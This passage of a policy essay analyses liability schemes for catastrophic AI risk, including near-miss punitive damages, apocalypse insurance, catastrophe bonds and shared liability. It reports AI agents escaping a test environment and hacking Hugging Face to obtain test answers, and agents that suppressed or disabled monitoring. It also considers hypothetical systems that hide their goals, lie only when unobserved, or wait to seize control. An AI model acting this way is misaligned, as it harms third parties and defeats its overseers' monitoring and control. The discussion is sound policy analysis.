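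Weil accepts that punitive damages can cover only so much harm. In Weil's account, if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the most that anyone can insure. If the most anyone can insure is $100 billion, that comes to $100 trillion, or about 10 million deaths. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit falls to $1 trillion, or 100,000 deaths. Covering extinction in full would require 800,000 near misses that reached court for every extinction. If a system had more than a 1-in-800,000 chance of causing extinction, even a certain $100 billion award would be too small.

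### Discretion and accuracy

Hanson chose a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, according to Weil, who discussed it with him. Weil doubts that the formula would limit their discretion much. Many of the conditions are matters of degree, so a jury would still have to decide, for example, whether a system that was only partly improving itself met the condition. In the earlier example, a dispute over two conditions could move the award from $4.86 billion to $43.7 billion.

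That is still a narrower range than Weil's formula allows. If one expert puts the chance of extinction at one in 10 million and another at one in 100,000, the jury has to pick a figure from $8 billion to $800 billion. Developers could also see more clearly from Hanson's checklist how to reduce their damages. For example, an engineer who wanted to cut them by two-thirds could work on preventing deception.

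Weil's stronger criticism is that Hanson's formula is only loosely connected to the danger. It gives the same weight to stealing property as to fighting the owners for control, and nobody has shown that either makes extinction three times as likely. It also multiplies the harm that victims happened to suffer. Suppose two systems come equally close to causing a catastrophe, but one does $50 million of harm and the other $5 billion. The second developer would owe about 83 times as much under Hanson's formula, but the same punitive damages under Weil's, because the uninsurable risk was the same.

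Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil, suggested a compromise in which researchers would work out what Weil's formula implies and then design a simpler rule that gives roughly the same answers. Weil liked the idea. Experts could present such a rule to juries, or legislators could write it into a statute and require juries to follow it. He did not think anyone yet knew how to design one.

Until somebody does, Hanson's approach seems better suited to a statute that has to be predictable, and Weil's to a court with good evidence about a particular system. If at most $100 billion can be paid, the difference may matter less than it appears, because a jury award of $800 billion would pay out no more than one of $400 billion.

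### What American law allows

Few victims of a near miss could prove the malice or recklessness that American courts require for punitive damages. Weil compares recklessness to gross negligence, which is conduct so careless that even an ordinarily careless person would avoid it.

Requiring egregious conduct for punitive damages makes little sense if the purpose is deterrence, since a defendant can escape liability without having behaved badly. Calandrillo (2012) therefore argues that courts should award punitive damages even without egregious conduct when a defendant has previously escaped liability. He also warns that enormous awards for merely offensive behaviour can deter too much. Weil points out, however, that many judges and scholars think punitive damages should express society's disapproval, and on that view it seems wrong to punish a company that took reasonable care.

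Ramakrishnan thinks existing law would reach further than Weil believes. He writes that a developer would invite punitive damages if it defended its release of a dangerous model by arguing that it had no way to reduce the danger. A court could treat that as conscious disregard of a known and substantial risk. This might help plaintiffs in some near-miss cases, but the award would punish the developer's recklessness and need not reflect the chance of extinction.

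Ramakrishnan also warns that safety testing can produce evidence that the company knew about a risk, which exposes it to punitive damages. A developer might therefore prefer not to test. Weil's formula partly accounts for this because N includes risks that the developer reasonably should have known about, but a jury would still have to guess the results of the tests that weren't run.

The Constitution's guarantee of due process is another obstacle. Courts want defendants to have fair notice of what they might owe, and they are reluctant to let punitive damages greatly exceed compensatory damages. The ratio is 200 to 1 in the drug trial, almost 8,000 to 1 in Hanson's $394 billion case, and 8,100 to 1 for an $81 billion punitive award on top of $10 million in compensation. Weil says some precedents support high multiples, and that a statute announcing the rule in advance might give defendants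 enough notice.

There is also no precedent for calculating punitive damages from harm that did not happen. If a court followed existing law strictly, the damages for a quick and painless extinction would be zero, because damages for a death usually leave out the victim's own loss of life and no relatives would survive to make a claim. Weil doesn't expect a judge who agreed with the rest of his argument to accept this absurd result, but he would prefer legislators to change the rule.

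Weil thinks courts are unlikely to adopt his plan without legislation. They have not followed Polinsky and Shavell, whom he calls much more prestigious than himself, and they have no way of dropping the recklessness requirement for AI alone. A legislature could do that, and could announce the rule before the first accident. But Weil admits that statutes reforming this area of law almost always make it harder to sue, as the Illinois bill that OpenAI backed would do. He hopes politicians who are seriously considering a ban or a pause will come to see liability as the moderate choice.

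Weil was still advocating punitive damages for uninsurable risks in a February 2026 talk announced by Harvard College (2026). Ramakrishnan lists his paper, under a new title, as forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027.

### Trout's objections

Trout made four objections to Weil's plan in 2024, and Weil has answered similar points in interviews and essays. One objection is that the plan is unprecedented, may violate due process and would require a change throughout tort law. Weil had already raised most of these difficulties himself. Legislation limited to AI would avoid changing the rest of tort law and might help with the other two difficulties.

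Trout also expects courts to improvise their risk estimates, which would vary widely and leave out some of the available information. Weil replies that juries don't need to be accurate as long as they are unbiased, because a developer decides how careful to be based on what it expects to pay on average. He adds that regulators also have to estimate the danger when they decide how strict to be, and have to do it earlier and with less information.

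The reply about regulators is good, but the limit on what a developer can pay weakens the reply about averages. Suppose the right award is $81 billion, and juries are equally likely to award nothing or $162 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer that can pay only $100 billion expects to pay $50 billion, so even unbiased errors leave it with too little incentive to take care.

Trout also objects that the threat of such awards gives developers a vague signal about what to fix, and that they might find good lawyers a safer investment than good safety research. For a developer facing an $81 billion claim, legal work that reduced its chance of losing from 60% to 50% would be worth $8.1 billion. Weil sees an advantage in letting developers work out the right precautions, since they know more than regulators do. That answers the objection about vagueness better than the one about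 lawyers. His plan would also require developers to get an insurer's approval before release, when they have no lawsuit to defend, but the insurer would take the quality of their lawyers into account.

Trout would prefer a government fee that developers pay before anything goes wrong, but he still gives near misses a role. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes limited strict liability, backed by compulsory insurance, for accidents that cause a catastrophe or easily could have caused one. A near miss would trigger these rules, and the developer would pay for the harm that the accident did.

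His remaining objection is that accidents correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find. Weil answers that a scheme like his needs only a high probability that a dangerous system will have at least one such accident before it causes a catastrophe, not thousands of them. If the law is already in place, the expectation of a lawsuit may be enough to make developers careful. He concedes that punitive damages will not deter a developer that is confident its system will have no such accident. In that case, he says, governments may have to consider a backstop such as requiring official approval, as they do for new medicines.

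## Whether preventing near misses would also prevent extinction

The case for near-miss damages assumes that a system dangerous enough to cause extinction will usually cause a smaller accident first, with victims who can sue, and that whatever prevents the smaller accident will also make extinction less likely. Hanson and Weil defended both premises when there were few accidents to test them on. In 2026, AI agents broke into company and government computers, which provides some real cases.

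### Would a smaller accident come first?

Hanson expects near misses because the disaster he describes in *Foom Liability* needs so many things to go wrong. An AI trying to improve itself has to find a huge, secret innovation that helps with a very wide range of tasks and keeps producing rapid gains until the AI's abilities have grown by many orders of magnitude. The AI must also become an agent, and its values must change radically. Its owners must fail to notice anything worrying, or fail to act on it, until the AI can hide its plans from them or fight them off.

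The strength of this argument depends on whether the failures occur independently. Suppose a catastrophe requires eight failures, each with an independent 50% chance of happening. All eight would happen in one case out of 256, and six or seven would happen in 36 cases, so there would be 36 near misses for every catastrophe. If each failure had a 90% chance, there would be only about 1.2. If a single cause, such as an AI's very high intelligence, produced all eight together, there might be none.

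An AI system capable of taking control might also be able to wait until it was more likely to succeed. Suppose its chance of success would rise from 50% to 99.99% within a few weeks. Failed attempts are the near misses that leave victims who can sue, and waiting would reduce them from one in two attempts to one in 10,000. In the earlier example, covering extinction in full required 800,000 near misses in court for every extinction, but systems that waited would produce only one for every 9,999 catastrophes. The developer would owe nothing before such a system acted, because until then it would pass its tests and injure nobody.

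Daniel Filan raised a similar worry with Weil in the AXRP interview, and Weil gave two reasons why a dangerous system might reveal itself early. The first is that its goal may be narrow. The system in Weil's drug trial example may aim only to influence the results of that trial, so it would already have achieved its goal by the time the staff found out. If a developer could show it had been confident that the system's goal was this narrow, it might not have risked anything much worse, but Weil doubts that many developers could show this.

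His second reason is that waiting is dangerous for the system too. Its developer may retrain it and change its goals, so it may prefer to act now despite poor odds. Weil imagines a system that defrauds people online to gain resources, and perhaps takes over the server it runs on, before engineers shut it down. The people it defrauded could sue. This is a good answer to the case of the patient system, but it assumes the system expects to be retrained before it is strong enough to succeed. If its abilities grow quickly, or if it can hide its goals from the people retraining it, it has less reason to hurry.

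Weil also argues that a developer can't know in advance which kind of system it has. Even if one system would give no warning, a slightly different one probably would, so the developer still has some reason to be careful.

### Deterrence without any lawsuits

The policy could work even if no near miss ever happened. Weil hopes that developers who expect enormous damages will take enough care to avoid them, just as drivers slow down for a speed camera to avoid a fine.

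Filan replied that ten near misses would still be much better than one, because victims don't always sue and juries vary. If each near miss had a 50% chance of leading to a lawsuit, a developer would have a 50% chance of avoiding a lawsuit after one near miss, but only about one chance in 1,000 after ten. Weil agreed, though he said he risked seeming callous about the people who would be hurt.

A policy that works through expectations is hard to evaluate. Five years without an incident might mean that developers had become careful, that their systems were harmless anyway, or that a dangerous system was waiting to act.

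Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that his method fails if near misses are unlikely. He told Filan that he does not know how likely different kinds of harm are, or whether some kinds of failure have no associated smaller accidents. People who mainly fear a deceptive and patient AI should therefore expect the least from near-miss damages, even though they may be the most worried about extinction.

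### Events with no victim

Hanson and Weil both start with an accident that injured someone, so a court would have an injury on which to base an award. Some participants in the online debate about Hanson's idea objected that it would not, because they took "near miss" in its aviation sense. In aviation, the term usually means that two aircraft passed too close and landed safely, which leaves nobody with an injury to sue over.

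But some of the most alarming events might have no victim. McCluskey imagines an AI that hacks and blackmails its way into apparent control of several nuclear arsenals, then gets shut down without clear harm to innocent people. He suggests a penalty of about $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten. Such an event would be much better evidence of extinction-level risk than a dishonest drug trial, but it would be harder to sue over. Hanson's formula includes a fixed sum, so it produces an award even when the harm is zero, but somebody would still need a legal right to claim it. A government fine would avoid that problem if legislators had authorised one.

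Other accidents fall between these two cases, with a victim but no obvious monetary loss. For example, if an AI system copies a company's private files and does nothing with them, the company may struggle to show that it lost much money.

### Preventing the accident without curing the fault

Even if near misses are common, developers might learn to prevent them while leaving the larger danger in place. Weil calls this a Goodharting problem, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people try to improve the measure itself. If developers pay only for accidents that reach court, they have a reason to reduce the number of those accidents in the cheapest way.

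Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing a near miss that would cost its developer $10 billion in damages, so the expected damages are $100 million. The developer could spend $40 million on repairing the underlying fault, which would halve both the chance of a near miss and the chance of extinction. Or it could spend $5 million on a filter that blocks 90% of near misses but doesn't change the chance of extinction.

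| Precaution | Cost | Expected damages | Total | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 million | $100 million | Unchanged |
| Repair | $40 million | $50 million | $90 million | Halved |
| Filter | $5 million | $10 million | $15 million | Unchanged |
| Both | $45 million | $5 million | $50 million | Halved |

If the filter did not exist, the developer would pay $40 million for the repair. Once the developer has the cheap filter, the more valuable repair would save only another $5 million in damages, so the developer no longer has an incentive to pay for it.

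Weil's formula is supposed to prevent this by raising the award when near misses become rarer. After the filter, the award would rise to $100 billion, so the expected bill would still be $100 million and the repair would again be worth its price. But a filter that blocked 99% of near misses would require an award of $1 trillion. If the developer and its insurers could pay only $100 billion, its expected bill would fall to $10 million, and it would again skip the repair. The court would also have to know how much rarer the filter had made near misses.

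Liability also skews developers' choice toward the filter over the repair, because other companies can copy safety research. Weil points out that markets supply too little of this research for the same reason, and that liability alone doesn't solve the problem. If a developer discovered how to make AI systems honest, its rivals would have fewer accidents too, but the developer would save only its own damages. A filter fitted to one product has no such benefits for others, so liability under-rewards only the research. Weil suggests prizes and other subsidies to make up the difference.

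Some filters might make matters worse. Suppose the drug company's engineers penalise their system in training each time they catch it lying. The system might learn to be honest, or it might learn to lie only when nobody can check. Either result would stop the lawsuits, but the second would also leave the company without a warning that something was wrong.

Many precautions reduce both risks. Having people review the emails that a developer's AI agents send may stop an ordinary fraud or something much more dangerous. Secure test environments prevent small intrusions and may also contain a system that attempts something more serious, at least until one is capable enough to get out. How often a precaution works against both risks depends on the technology, and lawyers can't settle it by choosing a better formula.

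### Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a test. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

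Hugging Face and some of its customers were the victims. MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach* reports that the company found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence that the agents had altered public models, datasets or software. Five of the datasets belonged to customers, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report that draws on NBC News.

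Hugging Face, the company with the clearest claim, chose not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the models had done (TechSpot, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, 2026). Hugging Face may have good commercial reasons to stay on friendly terms with a large AI developer, and other victims in the same industry may have them too.

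On 29 September a public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in California. LASST claims it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It wants a court order against similar conduct. OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Under a California law signed in 2025, OpenAI cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

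California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a second suit on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK notes that these were the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. The state is seeking court orders, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

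Both plaintiffs rely on the idea of external harm. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) objects to making the public pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments, and LASST accuses the company of "externalizing the harms" of its decisions. But neither plaintiff asks for compensatory damages or asks the court to price a larger disaster that might have happened.

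### The Medicare portal and other intrusions

On 18 June, a few weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it wrote to a publicly available email address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI says the model did not access personal health records or other sensitive data.

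Information Age reports in *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* that the agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites in all. The known harm to Australia was mostly extra work and worry. The government set up a task force, began reviewing its computer security, and considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October.

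OpenAI and Anthropic were both involved. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests. Information Age reported that Anthropic told the Australian inquiry it had found no cases involving Australian government websites.

OpenAI never intended to release the prototype used in the Hugging Face test, and the model that reached the Medicare data was also unreleased. An insurance requirement that applied only when a company put a system on sale would not have covered either model, so the requirement would have to apply to training and testing too.

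### Evidence about the two premises

The intrusions are good evidence that AI systems can cause small accidents before they cause a catastrophe, which counts against the view that dangerous behaviour will stay hidden until then. One company lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, and by October it had notified over 100 organisations of security incidents.

However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get test answers, and they resemble the narrow system in Weil's drug trial more than a patient system with larger aims. We can't infer from their failures how often a patient system would make a mistake. Warnings may also become harder to see. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes two OpenAI reports that Bonta cites. In one, OpenAI found that agents used inside the company could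 suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. In the other, it found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

A victim also has to know about an accident to sue over it. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not reported it. The chance of a lawsuit therefore depends partly on the developer's honesty.

Near-miss damages would discourage that honesty. The Hugging Face attack plausibly meets four of Hanson's conditions, if California is right about the poor monitoring: the systems acted as agents, could do a wide range of tasks, lacked proper supervision and took other people's property. With the values used in the earlier example, OpenAI would owe at least $810 million. A company that expected to owe that much for each incident would have a strong reason not to report those nobody else had noticed. Near-miss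 damages would therefore probably need to be paired with a law requiring companies to report incidents. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome this.

The evidence for the second premise is mixed. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. It also says it made its test environments more isolated, tightened network access and increased monitoring. These precautions should prevent further intrusions, and they would also help against a more dangerous system unless it could defeat them. But they contain a misbehaving system without making it behave better, and a system that can switch off its monitoring can already defeat one of them.

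OpenAI has also put more effort into fixing the underlying fault. Kwon said the company had substantially raised the share of its computing power devoted to alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, to a "low double-digit percentage". If that work succeeds, it could reduce the risk of extinction as well as intrusions. Outsiders can't yet tell whether it is succeeding, or how much of this computing power goes to research and how much to catching misbehaviour afterwards.

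### Was OpenAI afraid of damages?

OpenAI started its review before either of the two California suits was filed. It found the Australian breach in August while looking through training incidents after the Hugging Face attack, and LASST did not sue until the end of September. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents.

The penalties in California's suit look small by comparison. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than the daily cost of the search. A court might count many more violations, and the profits that California wants OpenAI to give up could be worth far more. Still, the company probably wasn't spending at this rate just to avoid the penalties.

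Reputation and political pressure seem to explain OpenAI's response better than fear of damages does. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had to rebuild trust. An executive would be expected to tell politicians that, but it fits the circumstances. Governments in several places were considering new rules or investigating the company, and a developer whose agents break into other people's computers may find it hard to sell those agents. Legal worries may also have contributed, since a company can expect lawsuits before anyone files them, as Weil assumes.

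This shows that the ordinary risk of being sued was not enough to prevent the intrusions or to get Australia a prompt warning. It doesn't test Weil's plan, because OpenAI never faced punitive damages for a disaster that didn't happen.

LASST and California are asking judges to order changes in how OpenAI works. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz that he hopes an order would lead the whole industry to change its development practices. Court orders are useful in cases like these because they can bind a developer even when the victim has lost little money. But a judge who orders particular safeguards has to know which ones work, and liability was attractive mainly because nobody in government would need to know that.

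## Payment before the catastrophe

Near-miss damages depend on an accident that may never happen or may go unnoticed. Nate Soares's 2023 proposal avoids this problem by making developers pay before anything goes wrong. Other writers want a larger pool of money to compensate victims of a disaster when the damages exceed what one developer and its insurers can pay.

### Apocalypse insurance

Matt Levine pointed out in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* (2025) that nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. An insurer could therefore sell a reckless developer any amount of extinction cover for almost nothing, and the developer would have no more reason to take care than before.

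Soares, who posts online as So8res, would therefore have the developer immediately pay each person for the risk it imposes on them. He compares this to air travel, where a plane flying over your house has a tiny chance of crashing into it, and in principle you could charge the airline for that risk. If the risk is small and flying is profitable, the airline can pay everyone enough to make the risk worth accepting and still make money. A developer that couldn't pay everyone enough would have to stop. Soares was writing for libertarians, who dislike government restrictions but generally accept that people should pay for the damage they do to others.

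Because this payment is made before the disaster, it doesn't depend on there being survivors or a working court afterward, so it can give developers an incentive to reduce even the risk of extinction. But it makes a developer more careful only if the developer pays less as it becomes safer.

One reader of the post estimated that the bill might be about $100 billion a year. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, put the chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 at 0.38%. The reader valued the world at 20 years of its economic output and spread 0.38% of that value over 77 equal yearly instalments. The arithmetic is right. The world produced about $105 trillion in 2023, so 20 years of output is $2.1 quadrillion. The 0.38% share is $8 trillion, and a 77th of that is $104 billion.

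This comes to $13 a year for each of 8 billion people. In return, each person would accept an average chance of about one in 20,000 of dying each year. At the American figure of $10 million per life, that risk is worth about $490. The reader had left out the value of human lives and called the result a vast underestimate.

Other people would also start from a higher probability. Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median answer was 5%. Soares thinks nearly everyone working on the problem puts the chance of losing much of the future's value at 10% or more.

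| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Yearly bill if the world is worth 20 years of output | Yearly bill at $10 million per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | $104 billion | $3.9 trillion |
| 5% | $1.4 trillion | $52 trillion |
| 10% | $2.7 trillion | $104 trillion |

The last figure is about equal to the world's annual output, so a developer facing that bill would have to stop, which Soares would welcome. Even the lowest figure is most of the $131 billion Anthropic had on hand this autumn, although the whole industry would share the bill. Equal instalments are also based on the assumption that the danger is the same every year. If all the danger fell in the next ten years, the $8 trillion would come to $800 billion a year.

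### Setting a price for everyone

Several readers objected that nobody could set the probability. Markets usually produce good prices because people who guess wrong lose money, but someone who bets on extinction can't collect if it happens. Two people could avoid this problem by reversing the payments. An optimist pays a pessimist $100 a year until 2030, and if the world is still there, the pessimist pays back $200 a year until 2040. The reader who did the calculation thought that bets like this might give a better price than an official would, but couldn't work out how to build a scheme on them. One difficulty is that the optimist has to trust the pessimist to repay, and people who expect to be dead by 2030 have little reason to save for it.

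Without such a market, a government would have to choose the number. Another reader worried that officials who can charge people for harm they haven't yet done might use that power against many activities a free society should allow.

Soares would let developers pay partly with a share of the wealth they expect to create, which opens a large loophole. Suppose a company says it will keep 10% of the universe if it succeeds and give humanity the other 90%. Instead of paying $100 billion a year, it offers humanity 91%. On paper the extra 1% is worth far more than $100 billion, but the company has spent nothing and trains its systems exactly as before. Banning such offers could also do harm, because a large cash bill might stop a project with a 0.38% chance of destroying the world and a 99% chance of making it a utopia. Soares partly foresaw the problem and thought that a developer should perhaps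 borrow only against the value it adds, not the value a safer rival would have created a little later. That would make the loophole smaller, but somebody would have to estimate how much value the developer adds.

Some people might not accept the risk at any price. One reader said he would take a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse any amount if he already had $50 million. A developer endangers everyone at once, so a single refusal could block it. Airlines don't need each householder's consent because governments decide how much risk is acceptable. That seems fair for a one-in-a-million risk, since most people accept larger risks to save a little time. With a 16% risk, compulsory payment would impose the risk on many people who would refuse it at any price.

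Soares agreed that the proposal was underspecified and said he had not meant for anyone to enact it. He was defending the principle that risking other people's lives and property without being able to pay for the damage is an indirect form of theft, and that if the harm would kill the victims, they have to be paid beforehand. He wants governments to agree on and enforce a worldwide shutdown of AI development, because he doubts that the world could organise the payments.

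Most of these objections are about how much a developer owes, not whether it owes anything, so the principle still stands. But a principle that produces bills anywhere from $100 billion to $100 trillion a year is of little use to a legislator. Reti and Weil, Trout, and Friedman have each designed something closer to a law.

### Catastrophe bonds

The catastrophe bonds that Reti and Weil propose in AI Frontiers would put investors' money aside for victims before any accident. The buyers would be hedge funds and other large investors. A separate legal entity, called a special purpose vehicle, would keep their money in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly coupon, which works like an insurance premium. (Reti has a commercial interest in the idea. His author page, AI Frontiers' *Daniel Reti*, lists him as head of Exona Lab, a startup that measures AI risk.)

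Investors want to earn much more than their average loss because nobody knows the real odds of a catastrophe. Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year, add four to six times that as a reward for the uncertainty, and arrive at a coupon of 10% to 14%. They think five large developers could each pay about $10 million a year, which together would support their initial estimate of $350 million to $500 million in cover. They expect the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, especially if governments made the bonds compulsory. Even $5 billion would cover only 500 deaths at $10 million each.

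The coupon would include a surcharge based on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety practices. Papyshev and colleagues would similarly charge more for systems whose behaviour is hard to predict. But a developer that pays $10 million a year can't save more than that, and Reti and Weil say leading laboratories already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. The saving might pay for some extra testing, but it wouldn't persuade anyone to delay a major release. If cover grew to $5 billion, each of the five developers would pay $100 million to $140 million a year and have more reason to improve its score.

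The bond's terms also have to define what counts as a catastrophe. The bond could pay when a court awards damages, which is accurate but slow. It could pay when something measurable happens, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own. That would be quicker, but a reader of AI Frontiers asked what would count as an AI controlling money if the account was in the name of a human who did whatever the AI wanted. Or the bond could pay when AI losses across the industry pass a set total. That would avoid disputes over whose system did the damage, but careful developers would share the cost of damage done by careless ones. Reti and Weil suggest a combination, in which a measurable event freezes the money and a court later confirms that the developer is liable.

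They also hope that people can learn from the price how dangerous AI is. If investors won't buy the bonds at a plausible price, the risk may be higher than developers and regulators assumed. But the price is hard to interpret. A 12% coupon could mean that investors expect to lose 2% a year and want another 10% for the uncertainty, or that they expect to lose 4% and want another 8%. Investors who hadn't bet against technology shares would also charge extra, because an AI disaster would probably bring those shares down at the same time. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* adds that neither buyers nor sellers of insurance know how to price threats this new and poorly understood.

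The bond's price can't reflect the risk of extinction. Losing money doesn't matter to an investor who dies in the catastrophe, so he has no reason to charge more for a system that might kill everyone. Reti and Weil's claim that the bonds would make extinction less likely therefore depends on the index. If the assessors marked down a developer whose system hid its intentions, the developer would have a reason to fix the system. But investors care about the index only if it predicts losses that the bond covers, so they wouldn't object if the assessors ignored dangers that matter only for extinction.

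So far, insurers seem more interested in protecting AI companies' buildings than in covering harm done by their models. Singh reports in *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds to cover AI data centre risks* that in April 2026 insurers were considering bonds that could provide up to $1 billion for one or more data centres, mainly against natural disasters such as earthquakes and hurricanes. That is at least twice what Reti and Weil think the five developers could initially support for harm done by their models.

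### The state as insurer of last resort

Trout and colleagues expect that AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not overwhelm them. They think insurers could hardly cover anything larger, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure. Insurers offer far less cover today. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re limits its cover for errors by AI models to $50 million. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Some industry officials want the American government to provide a backstop.

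A free backstop subsidizes risk, because developers keep the profits and taxpayers pay for the disasters. Trout argues that governments already provide one, since they can't credibly promise to abandon the victims of a huge disaster or let a critical industry fail. His 2024 plan would make developers pay for that protection. Any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would owe a fee for each training run.

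A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and regularly surveyed experts would estimate how likely it was. The experts would include the developers, who know the most and have the strongest incentive to lie. Trout would therefore pay respondents using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted.

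Suppose the survey asks experts whether a disaster has more than a 1% chance of happening, and what percentage of the other experts will say yes. On average they predict 20%, but 40% say yes. Everyone who said yes then earns a bonus, because that answer was more common than predicted. The method encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. An expert who believes the answer is yes will usually expect more people to say yes than the group predicts on average, so she does best to answer honestly if she expects most of the others to do the same.

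A developer could still lose more from a higher fee than it gained from the bonus, so Trout suggests that the government leave out a developer's own answers when calculating that developer's fee. Developers could all agree to report low risks, but each would be tempted to cheat by reporting higher ones and raising its rivals' fees. He would also fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers, and make sure that independent experts greatly outnumbered the developers.

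The method can get experts to report their beliefs honestly, but those beliefs may still be wrong. In the survey that Friedman cites, the median expert put the chance of extinction at 5%, while a tenth of them put it at 25% or more, and there is no record of past extinctions to show whose estimates are more reliable. A survey also covers only the disasters that somebody thought to ask about. *Dark Speculation* (2025) treats this as the main limit on current estimates of catastrophic AI risk. It proposes that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. That might improve Trout's list of questions, though some dangers would still be missing.

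Trout concedes in a footnote that governments are judgment-proof against existential risks too. His fee could still deter a developer, because the developer pays it whether or not a disaster follows. Trout says the plan could be seen as a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm their activity does to others. A developer would owe the $80 billion calculated earlier for a training run with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The plan is close to Soares's idea and can also give developers an incentive to prevent extinction, but the government would collect the money instead of 8 billion people.

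Whether the fee would make developers more careful depends on how it is calculated. Trout criticises the fees that American nuclear operators paid for a similar guarantee because they depended only on a plant's maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run their plants more safely. His own plan could easily repeat this mistake, because he recommends basing the fee on computing power, and his sample survey question is about the risk from an AI trained with a given amount of it. Two developers that used the same amount of computing power would then pay the same fee, even if only one had tested its model for months. The fee would discourage large training runs, which may be useful in itself. For it to reward careful developers, the survey would have to cover each developer's safety practices, and the experts answering it would have to know what those were.

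The fees could also pay for safety research. Trout would let developers choose which projects to support and have the government add to their contributions under a formula called quadratic financing. A project's total funding would be the sum of the square roots of the contributions, squared. A project given $1 million by each of four developers would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government, while a project given $4 million by a single developer would receive no government money. Projects that help several developers would therefore get the most public money. This deals with a weakness of liability, which under-rewards research that rivals can copy. But developers would presumably favour research that lowers their fees, so whether the money went towards preventing extinction would depend on the survey questions.

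### Shared liability among rivals

Friedman would let developers keep the money until it was needed to pay damages. If one of them caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest, even if they had nothing to do with the accident. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would also spread liability among companies, but among those that build and supply the product.

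Suppose there are five developers, each able to pay $100 billion, and one causes a disaster that does $500 billion of damage. It pays $100 billion and goes bankrupt. If the other four are equally risky, each owes $100 billion of the remainder. The victims receive full compensation, but the five developers have paid all they can. If the shares were unequal, some developers would owe more than they could pay, and the victims would not be fully compensated.

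The pool can therefore never pay more than the whole industry can. To show how much harm AI might do, Friedman cites Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. A $500 billion pool would cover Katrina's damage four times over but only about 3% of the pandemic's cost. The real limit might be lower, because a terrible AI accident could frighten investors and customers away from all five developers at once.

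Friedman's plan would change what developers gain from safety work. Suppose each of the five developers has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing such a disaster in a given year. Under ordinary liability, each expects to lose $100 million a year from its own accidents, and the plan would add $400 million from its rivals' accidents. A developer that invented a tool to halve the risk and gave it to the other four would save $50 million a year under ordinary liability and $250 million under the plan.

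This is the best argument for the proposal. Developers would have a financial reason to share safety research, which they now have reason to keep to themselves or not do at all. Friedman also expects them to agree on safety practices and outside audits, and to set up joint insurance funds, as many large American law firms have done. He suggests exempting them from competition law so they could do this without fear of prosecution. The exemption would have to be narrow, since companies that can agree to slow a release for safety can also agree to keep prices high.

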